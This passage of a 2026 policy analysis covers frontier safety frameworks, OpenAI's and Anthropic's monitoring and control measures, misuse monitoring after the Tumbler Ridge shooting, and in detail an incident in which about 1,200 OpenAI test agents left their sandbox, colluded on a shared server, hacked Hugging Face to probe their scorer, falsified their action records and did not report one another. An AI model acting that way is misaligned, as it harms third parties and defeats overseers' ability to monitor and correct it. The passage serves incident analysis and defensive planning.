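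In place of the automatic pause, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals that it grades in public, and a Risk Report every three to six months. Each Risk Report covers all the models Anthropic has released and the most dangerous ones it uses internally. For each threat model, the company describes what the models can do, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. It also has to explain why the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and a designated officer approve the report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too.

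Anthropic made four smaller revisions between April and July. It clarified the threshold for automated research twice, allowed the Trust to request outside reviews, and rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026.

Anthropic still makes a limited promise, in an appendix, to delay development. It will do so if it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either situation applies.

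In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on, and that this would make future agreements between companies and governments harder. He gave the company credit for admitting the change in advance. In a second post, he called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time and outsiders have to trust its judgement about what counts as a strong argument.

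Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and advocated the change, replied to such criticism in advance. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his own views, he wrote that the company had always been free to revise the policy. The company had also warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He thought the old approach of specific commitments had been a mistake.

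Karnofsky is right about the text, but an if-then commitment is useful to outsiders only if they can predict what the company will do. Each of Anthropic's reasons also supports a different change. If tests can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold, a detailed argument about risk is probably better than a yes-or-no answer. But a company could adopt such arguments and still promise to pause when it can't make a convincing one. Anthropic dropped the pause because of competition, which is unrelated to how well anyone can measure biological risk.

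### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations about six weeks after the rewrite. They used the model to find and repair flaws in their own software through a programme called Project Glasswing.

The scaling policy didn't require any of this. Of its four thresholds, two concerned biological and chemical weapons, one concerned sabotage by misaligned AI, and one concerned automated research. Hacking ability alone, however advanced, therefore couldn't trigger a safeguard. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by July without adding a threshold for hacking.

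Some of what Anthropic did had precedents in its published plans. It already tested each new model for dangerous abilities before release. Its 2024 plan for biological safeguards included different levels of access for different users, with checks on whether a partner was trustworthy and had a beneficial purpose. Those checks also make sense for a company that wants a hacking model. Version 3.1 of the policy, which took effect on 2 April, also stated that Anthropic could pause development whenever it thought appropriate.

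The rest appears to have been improvised, though Anthropic may have had unpublished plans. Its policy didn't specify what level of hacking ability would lead it to restrict a model, which safeguards would make a general release acceptable, or who should get early access and for how long. Glasswing also reversed the usual purpose of a safeguard by giving defenders the dangerous ability so that they could use it before attackers did, whereas the biological plan tries to keep a model's knowledge away from users.

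The decision therefore came mainly from general capacity, meaning people who noticed a problem, had the authority to delay a product, and could vet customers. This is evidence that a company can respond to a severe danger without a scenario plan for it. The response was much easier because testing revealed the danger before release and the company controlled access to the model. A company would have neither advantage if the model's weights were already public.

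A head start for defenders is also temporary. Mythos Preview was only about seven months ahead of the trend, so an organisation with a lot of old software to replace could still have been exposed when other companies' models caught up. A plan written before the model existed could have saved some time by identifying the most important software and its maintainers.

### OpenAI's overhaul of August 2026

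In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached its Critical threshold for hacking ability. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached this level and described it as able to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level.

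The trigger worked in that OpenAI noticed the ability before release and acted on it, but the plan behind the trigger was incomplete. The 2025 framework required staff to halt further development of a Critical model until they had specified adequate safeguards, but it didn't define those safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Instead, it designed many of the safeguards in August, while parts of Astra's training continued.

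OpenAI was also dealing with a breach in July, when another of its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what changed after the two events. The company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. Programs that run code written by a model now need stronger isolation, and OpenAI redesigned its networks so that a single break-in should not give a model access to the internet.

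OpenAI also expanded monitoring. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. A model might therefore have about an hour before someone stops it. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed much longer than that to break into AISI's hardened network, but a model that started closer to its target could do considerable damage in an hour.

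This is largely general capacity. The monitors look for behaviour that would be a bad sign in almost any incident, and the rule about false alarms settles in advance who may stop what. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work OpenAI monitors, which is similar to the 23.7% that Anthropic's early classifiers added. The two figures come from different settings, one from internal research and the other from a test of a customer product, and both may have fallen since. Still, they suggest that broad monitoring need not use much more computing power than a filter for one subject.

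By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies most on isolation and monitoring during training, when it knows least about how a model will behave. It trains frontier models without live internet access. It also has to assemble safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its standards.

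OpenAI promised in August to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework but has not published a new version since April 2025. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* notes that much of the document dates from 2023. OpenAI told reporters that the changes were part of a wider tightening of standards and not only a reaction to the breach.

*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains. The report gave critics reason to ask who would carry out the plans, because someone has to test whether models cross a threshold and press for a delay when one does. That work is the same whichever danger is involved.

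### A threshold met by forecast

By the autumn, Anthropic had to address its own threshold, which concerns AI speeding up AI research. The company worries that research could speed up so much that all the other dangers arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Its policy counts the threshold as met if the company observes or expects progress at double the previous rate, automation is plausibly responsible for a large part of the increase, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing power normally multiply a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, doubling the rate would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

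In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold at that point. A strict if-then commitment would make a great deal depend on the difference between 1.97 and 2, which no one can measure.

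On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A week earlier it had acknowledged that it had once failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. Acting on a forecast is a sensible response to that problem, because benchmark results show the effects of past research. But Zinner points out that outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic hasn't said which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them, and it redacted some of its forecasts from METR's published assessment.

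The policy set out Anthropic's plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by its own staff and models. Anthropic also planned ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' tendencies, and outside review of its Risk Reports. Nearly all of these measures would be useful regardless of the type of incident.

Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced this measure, which was not on the list, on 30 November. The company had also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and staff had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.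 Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

In the same post, he recommended waiting 60 to 90 days and said that Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time. Fourteen days is roughly an eighth of the current doubling time of METR's time horizons.

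## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Developers' safety frameworks depend on testing models for dangerous abilities, and those tests can cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards for the test. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the hacking, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest.

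On 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended, OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. Its staff had seen signs of trouble since late May.

### From the first signs to the shutdown

The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | What happened | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents in training leave one another messages on a shared internal server, then reach the internet without permission | An internal team notices some of this around 26 May |
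| 27 June | A security tool flags agents scanning the research network | On-call staff trace the activity to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out the server | OpenAI opens a security incident, finds that agents had taken control of the server, and takes it offline |
| 7–8 July | Agents regain internet access on 8 July | OpenAI had restarted its hacking tests the day before |
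| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cuts off their access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown attacker | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attacker reached its data |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI starts stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files | It tells Hugging Face, then the public |
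| 23–25 July | OpenAI continues its investigation | It locks down the research model's weights, then stops all training and use of the model |

Investigators later found that agents had been leaving files on the server since 20 April, about five weeks before the earliest staff observation that OpenAI describes.

All three security alerts at OpenAI came on a weekend. The alert on Sunday 19 July went off at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43 the agents were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert went off.

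Finding every copy of the model took longer. OpenAI staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work with that family of models, but on 29 July they shut down another version they had missed. Authority to stop a model is less useful without a complete list of where it is running.

### Why OpenAI didn't connect the signs

OpenAI concluded that agents' behaviour may "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". The response to the server outage illustrates this.

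On 5 July the security team found signs that a human intruder might have left, including an unauthorised administrator account. The team revoked credentials, closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the server and told the software's maker about the flaw. These steps would have been a good response to an ordinary break-in, but the intruders were OpenAI's own agents, and on 7 July the company resumed running agents on the same kind of test.

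The behaviour didn't fit OpenAI's safety planning either, which covered dangerous hacking ability but did little to protect anyone from a model that was still being tested. OpenAI had not placed either model at the Critical level for hacking, so the Preparedness Framework didn't require safeguards during their development. The research model was never going to be released, so safeguards designed for release would not have applied to it.

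The test also made the warning signs harder to interpret. A model in a hacking test is supposed to look for weaknesses, so the on-call staff may have assumed on 27 June that the scanning was part of the exercise. This is a guess, because OpenAI hasn't explained how its employees reasoned. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a review on the forum LessWrong, criticises this omission.

In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages, and on-call staff saw the same thing on 27 June. But the leaders responsible for the July response didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. OpenAI's summary of the findings, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

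According to CyberScoop, OpenAI considered the incident as much a failure of alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) as of security. The definition of a "control incident" that US agencies published in October would probably have covered both aspects, because it depends on what the agent did and not on which team is responsible.

### Hugging Face and an attacker it couldn't identify

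Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent was behind the attack, but not which model it used or who was running it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff closed the holes the attacker had used, rebuilt the affected machines, began replacing credentials, hired outside investigators and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. This response relied on general capacity that staff could also have used against a criminal gang, and most of it worked without anyone knowing the cause.

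Hugging Face's logs were especially useful because they helped the company recover more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, which it analysed with AI models in hours instead of days. When OpenAI got in touch on 20 July about the credentials it had found, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies could then establish that they were investigating the same incident.

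Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards unexpectedly blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Safeguards against one scenario, AI-assisted hacking, therefore obstructed the response to a real attack. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. It now advises other organisations to choose and vet such a model before they need it.

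Hugging Face did not cut off access until Monday 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) counts about 12,700 recovered actions from Saturday 11 July through that Monday, 91% of them before Monday. Several of the company's security systems had detected something over the weekend. *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work*, by Recorded Future, which sells threat-detection software, explains that Hugging Face's AI system had linked the signals but had not rated them serious enough to wake the response team in time.

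The agents took less than 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face machine to administrative access across several groups of machines, as security specialist Jeff Brown pointed out in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). A team that doesn't start work until Monday morning can't contain an attack that fast. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

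The harm was limited partly because of the agents' goal. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with hacking tests. They also gained the ability to change Hugging Face's source code, though a review found no unauthorised changes. An attacker who wanted to tamper with software that other companies download could have done far more damage with the same access.

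Uncertainty about the attacker's identity was also dangerous. Schneier (2026) remarked in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. For five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, the public could not rule out that such a model was responsible. OpenAI could have ended the uncertainty much sooner if it had known what its agents were doing.

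### General and specific remedies

OpenAI had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan before the breach. Afterwards it began adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour, alongside the wider overhaul of its safeguards in August. Its remedies range from measures that would help in almost any incident to repairs that apply only to this one.

| Remedy | Where it would help |
|---|---|
| Named people with authority to pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart | Almost any incident |
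| Round-the-clock paging, with a pause unless responders can establish a false alarm within 30 minutes | Almost any incident that monitoring can detect |
| Severity levels that determine when staff must escalate a warning sign | Incidents that show one of the listed signs |
| A tool that halts tests by task, type of agent or type of work | Most incidents during testing |
| Stronger network isolation, and monitoring of models' written reasoning | Most incidents involving agents in training or testing |
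| Training agents to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions | Incidents with similar causes |
| Removing the shared server from the research environment and disabling the hacking test | A repeat of this incident |

The most important addition may be the authority to approve or refuse a restart. OpenAI stopped the agents' access on 5 July, but gave them another chance when it resumed testing. Someone with that authority could have asked why the agents had attacked the server.

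On 27 June, responders let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new 30-minute rule, if the alert had counted as severe, they would have had to pause the test unless they could show that nothing was wrong. Anthropic shifted the burden of proof in the same way for its biological safeguards in 2024.

A rule like this produces needless pauses, but these usually cost little. If a pause wastes $50,000 of computing time but would prevent a breach costing $10 million, it is worth making whenever the chance of a breach is above 0.5%. For a service that customers depend on, the calculation must also include any harm from switching it off.

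The rule might have made a large difference on 19 July. If OpenAI had taken 30 minutes to page someone and another 30 to decide, it would have paused the tests at 13:03, which is 100 minutes before the agents were reading the stored secrets. This assumes that the alert would have qualified as severe and that responders could have stopped the tests at once. OpenAI is still building some of the tools needed to do this, including one that ends tests automatically if nobody answers the page.

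Even the general remedies reflect the incident that led to them. OpenAI's examples of what should trigger escalation include agents trying to get around a boundary, coordinating without permission and defeating another company's security. An agent that uses its legitimate access to pay unapproved accounts might do none of these. The paging system and decision rights would still help if a client's bank called about the payments, but OpenAI's monitors might not flag them.

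The most specific remedies address real causes of the incident. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. Teaching agents to stop when a task can't be done would remove one reason to look for a way around it, though agents may misbehave for other reasons.

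### Would newer monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had deployed by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Before the incident, this kind of monitoring already covered many of OpenAI's most advanced training runs and a large majority of the coding that agents did inside the company, but OpenAI had not applied it to these tests.

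The estimate benefits from hindsight, because during the investigation OpenAI made its monitor better at recognising the types of behaviour that had occurred in the incident. Catching that behaviour in old records is much easier than recognising a new kind of misconduct among millions of ordinary actions. The estimate also leaves out how many false alarms the monitor would raise in a normal week, which affects whether tired staff take the next alert seriously.

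Paging responders also doesn't stop an incident by itself. OpenAI's security tools had raised an alert two weeks before the breach, and the people who investigated it let the test continue. More than a day's warning would have been enough only if the responders had understood what they were seeing or had been under orders to pause the test.

These agents were also unusually easy to catch because they often wrote down that they were breaking the rules. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one that noted an attack on external systems was "outside intended scope" but continued because its peers were doing it. Only a handful of about 1,200 agents considered telling OpenAI, and none did. Developers therefore can't count on their agents to report one another, and future agents may reveal less in their reasoning.

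### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, to examine the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), mainly covers 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

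The investigators also found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. Hugging Face had initially inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers, but they had worked out how to produce those within hours of finding one another. Hugging Face contained the attack without understanding the motive, but a developer needs to understand it to prevent another attack.

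Agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts in the investigators' dataset, there were entries in which an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. These were small, obvious trials aimed at the scorer, but human investigators rely on the same transcripts, so developers need records that an agent can't alter.

Even this well-equipped investigation took longer than planned. OpenAI and the investigators had scheduled two days on OpenAI's premises, but the work took six because the first datasets were incomplete. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra), one of the investigators recalls that they discovered the falsified records on their second-to-last day, so a two-day visit would probably have missed them. The team estimated that it used $400,000 of computing credits, and it had to delegate much of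 the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

The investigation can't show whether OpenAI responded well, because its scope excluded safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and OpenAI's planned remedies (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The investigators also didn't check OpenAI's technical report, so the account of what staff noticed in May and June relies on OpenAI's own reporting, although much of it is embarrassing to the company.

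Critics were harsher about the response. Jake Williams, a security specialist quoted by IANS, called it "nothing short of negligence" that OpenAI had failed to add enough monitoring after discovering that agents were attacking the server. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, described a "colossal failure of supervision and procedure", but gave OpenAI some credit for disclosing its role quickly once it knew. Williams's criticism is hard to answer, because by 5 July OpenAI knew that its agents had just attacked its infrastructure.

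### Whether a better scenario plan would have prevented the breach

OpenAI's clearest failures were in escalation and authority, which suggests a need for more general capacity. But OpenAI already had monitoring tools, on-call staff and an incident process. Its responders seem not to have thought of an agent leaving its test environment as an emergency, and a scenario plan could have given them that idea.

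People had foreseen the danger. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the incident a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its creators didn't intend, and mentions a similar incident at Anthropic a few months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed after the breach that their models had hacked real systems during testing. A developer that runs hacking tests should therefore assign this class of incident a substantial share (r in the earlier formula) of its expected loss.

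Someone who foresees a class of incident may still not foresee its details. Cotra, who studies AI risk professionally, wrote that she began the investigation with five wrong ideas about what had happened. She had expected far fewer agents and much less communication, and had assumed the agents were trying to get the answers to their tasks. She was also surprised by how readily they risked failing their own tasks to help other agents, and by their attempts to manipulate records.

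A detailed plan based on those expectations could have failed badly. Staff watching each agent separately would have struggled to see that hundreds were cooperating. Hiding the answers more carefully would have helped little, because the agents could already generate them. Such a plan would have had a low f in the formula, even though the prediction that a model might escape was correct.

OpenAI's repairs in early July were a more direct test of a narrow plan. The security team knew that agents had attacked the server, and it closed the route they had used. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way onto the internet. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

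A broader plan would probably have worked much better. It could have given a few instructions for any test of a model's hacking ability: keep the model off the internet, halt the test at the first unauthorised connection, and don't restart until someone has explained what happened. These instructions don't depend on the number of agents, their motives or the flaw they exploit. If OpenAI had followed them, it would have had reason to stop in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July.

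The three missed opportunities are also evidence of more than bad luck. If each had independently had an even chance of leading staff to halt the agents and find the cause, staff would have missed all three only one time in eight. The failures more likely had a common cause, plausibly that staff did not recognise the scenario. If so, a clear rule about what the existing alerts meant would have helped more than additional alerts or more people on call.

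The plan would still have depended on general capacity, including someone watching the tests who had the authority to stop them on a Saturday. AISI's earlier research on such escapes did not prevent its own testing incident, which is a warning against relying on foresight alone. OpenAI's new escalation triggers combine the two kinds of preparation. People use a scenario to decide which signs are serious and a general response system to act on them.

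Developers may find it harder to recognise the next incident. Cotra warns that future agents could focus on deceiving human investigators instead of an automatic scorer, and OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may not resemble this one. An instruction to halt at the first unauthorised connection is useful only if a person, or a system the agents can't tamper with, can detect the connection.

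## Misuse monitoring and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In the Hugging Face breach, nobody had told the agents to attack another company. AI developers also have to deal with customers who intend harm, and much of what these customers do is too small in scale for a frontier safety framework to cover. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network of accounts that posed as a dating agency to defraud young men in Indonesia. A school shooting also falls below OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries. For such cases, developers rely mostly on general capacity. They monitor accounts, ban some users, and occasionally tell other companies or the police.

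### From an automated flag to the police

Software does the first check for misuse. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. These tools can cover hundreds of millions of users, but they often can't distinguish a novelist from someone planning an attack. A system that checks one message at a time will also miss warning signs that emerge only over a long conversation or across several.

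Trained staff then read the flagged material in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. They understand more than the software does, but they still see only what the user typed and what the model replied, which may not reveal whether the user can get a gun.

A ban stops a user from getting help through one account. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, for violations of all kinds (Anthropic, 2026). But a banned user can open a new account or go to another company, and the developer can then no longer track someone it was worried about. None of these steps works on an open-weight model that people run on their own computers, because the developer never sees the conversations and has no account to close.

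Sharing information between companies could help with users who move from one service to another, and it works best when companies can compare exact data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* records 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation. Another company can recognise a known image from its digital fingerprint without judging anyone's intentions. Companies cannot match violent fantasies this way, so they would have to share suspicions about particular people, who might be innocent and could lose access to several services at once.

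If companies don't share information, each may see only part of what a user is doing. NDTV, citing Axios, reports that a hacker allegedly used AI tools, including Chinese models, to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. The hacker reportedly asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding places to sell the data.

The police can do things that no developer can, such as visit a home or take away a gun. Before OpenAI refers a case to them, its investigators assess the risk using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. A referral achieves nothing unless the police act on it, and a mistaken one can do lasting harm to the user.

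### What OpenAI knew before the shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI did not tell the police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". AM 920 The Answer's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* describes the threshold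 for referral as an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarises an investigation by *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that Van Rootselaar had described gun violence over several days. Some employees took this as a sign of real danger and wanted to alert the police, but OpenAI's leaders decided against it.

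British Columbia, which is suing OpenAI, alleges that the reviewers had concluded the shooter posed a credible risk and had recommended a referral (Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* summarises the complaint). People who were at the school during the attack allege in their own lawsuits that executives responsible for public and political relations influenced the decision. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the allegations about its internal decision-making false and denied that concern for the company's image had outweighed safety. The courts have not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

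OpenAI's system for spotting returning users also missed Van Rootselaar's second account. According to O'Leary, the company discovered it only after her name became public. ChatGPT may also have helped her directly. *Mother Jones* reported that the chatbot had discussed weapons with her and advised her on getting around its safeguards, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). Detection worked only once, in June 2025, but that left eight months to act before the shooting.

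### An escalation rule that required imminence

OpenAI may well have applied its test correctly, because the attack was not imminent in June 2025. US prosecutors have charged an alleged accomplice and say that the accused and the shooter discussed preparations from November 2025, five months after the ban. The problem was the test itself, because monitoring is most useful when it detects danger early, and a rule that requires imminence excludes most early warnings.

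The process also had few options between banning a user and calling the police. Van Rootselaar was 17 when OpenAI banned her, so a parent might have been the obvious person to contact. But OpenAI introduced parental controls only that autumn, and they work only if a parent and child have linked their accounts.

The rule left a lot to judgement. In the summer of 2025, staff from several departments reviewed about ten cases to settle the criteria for referral. OpenAI had reported a high-school student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting. It chose not to report a teenager in Texas who had role-played a school shooting in detail and uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun. Mint reports that employees know of no violence by him since. A single outcome doesn't prove that the decision was right or, in the case of Tumbler Ridge, that every similar user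 is dangerous.

At that meeting, the investigations team pushed for far more referrals than the 15 to 30 OpenAI typically made in a year. The legal team argued for more privacy.

Before the shooting, OpenAI seems to have loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police. O'Leary wrote on 26 February 2026 that the company had begun working with outside experts on the criteria "several months ago". Under the new criteria, a user need not mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June. But it apparently didn't go back and apply them to that account. If it had reopened its most serious closed cases when it changed the criteria, it might have alerted the police without detecting anything new.

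An exercise could also have exposed the gap. NDTV reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios the company has teams work through different scenarios. Staff who had rehearsed a case in which a teenager seemed dangerous but had no date in mind would have found that their rule gave them no good way to handle it.

It is much less certain that a referral would have prevented the attack. Police already knew the household from several mental health calls, most recently in spring 2025, and had seized guns from the home and later returned them to their lawful owner. A relative told *The Globe and Mail* that police returned the guns about a month before the shooting, so a warning in June could have reached them in time to affect that decision. Whether keeping the guns would have made a difference depends partly on which guns the shooter used. Police said in February that they had never seized the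 main weapon, but a court filing reported in November alleges that they had returned a gun used in the attack.

### Changes since the shooting

In O'Leary's letter, OpenAI promised direct contacts for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks on the thresholds in its automated systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reports.

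OpenAI announced further measures on 30 October, this time specific to the scenario. ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks and give users it estimates to be under 18 less practical information about weapons. It will also be able to end a conversation if the user keeps fixating on hurting someone.

OpenAI also disclosed that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. At that rate, it would make at least 800 in a year, more than 26 times the top of the earlier range. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI didn't say how many referrals concerned specific people or led to arrests. OpenAI also didn't give the number of users or conversations for comparison.

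OpenAI wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to a news report about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The dates imply that he was arrested around 20 June, so the referral can't have been one of the 200. Better evidence may come in early 2027, when OpenAI has promised the first of its six-monthly safety reports, though it hasn't committed to publishing error rates or the outcomes of referrals.

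Canada had not passed a new federal law by late September. The federal government's digital safety bill, C-34, would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and to have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide or violence. Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, also asked for changes to the Criminal Code. The federal justice minister's office replied that criminal law already applies to technology companies.

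Most of the legal action is in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Chiang (2026), in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, counts 30 suits filed in September on top of seven from victims' families. Eby said OpenAI had brought on the new suits by walking away from mediation (Winnipeg Free Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province then sued as well. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the victims' and families' cases, arguing in motions quoted by Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are.

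On 3 December a federal judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered that the chat logs be made public. OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law and the police investigation, but neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The judge allowed only narrow redactions, including the removal of advice about weapons. The release will let outsiders judge how clear the warning was, but unlike the reviewers in June 2025, they will know what happened next.

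### What a lower bar would cost

Developers could do harm by reporting every user who worries them, although such a policy may seem appealing after a mass shooting. OpenAI argued in 2025 that unannounced police visits can cause real distress to a young person and their family. People who expect to be reported may also stop confiding in a chatbot, including those it might have steered towards help.

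Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, warned against opening the "floodgates" to police reports. He wanted companies to publish their escalation standards and the number of reports they make each year. If those standards proved too strict, he wanted the government to help develop uniform ones instead of leaving each company to lower its own.

A lower bar produces many false alarms, as a calculation with illustrative numbers shows (no developer has published the real ones). Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and 50 of them will commit a serious attack within a year. If the software flags 40 of them and 0.1% of all other users, it flags about 500,000 harmless people, and only about one in 12,500 flagged users is a future attacker.

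Reviewers then decide whom to refer. Under a strict rule, they refer a quarter of the flagged attackers and one in 10,000 of the harmless people. Under a loose rule, they refer three-quarters of the attackers and one in 100 of the harmless people.

| | Strict rule | Loose rule |
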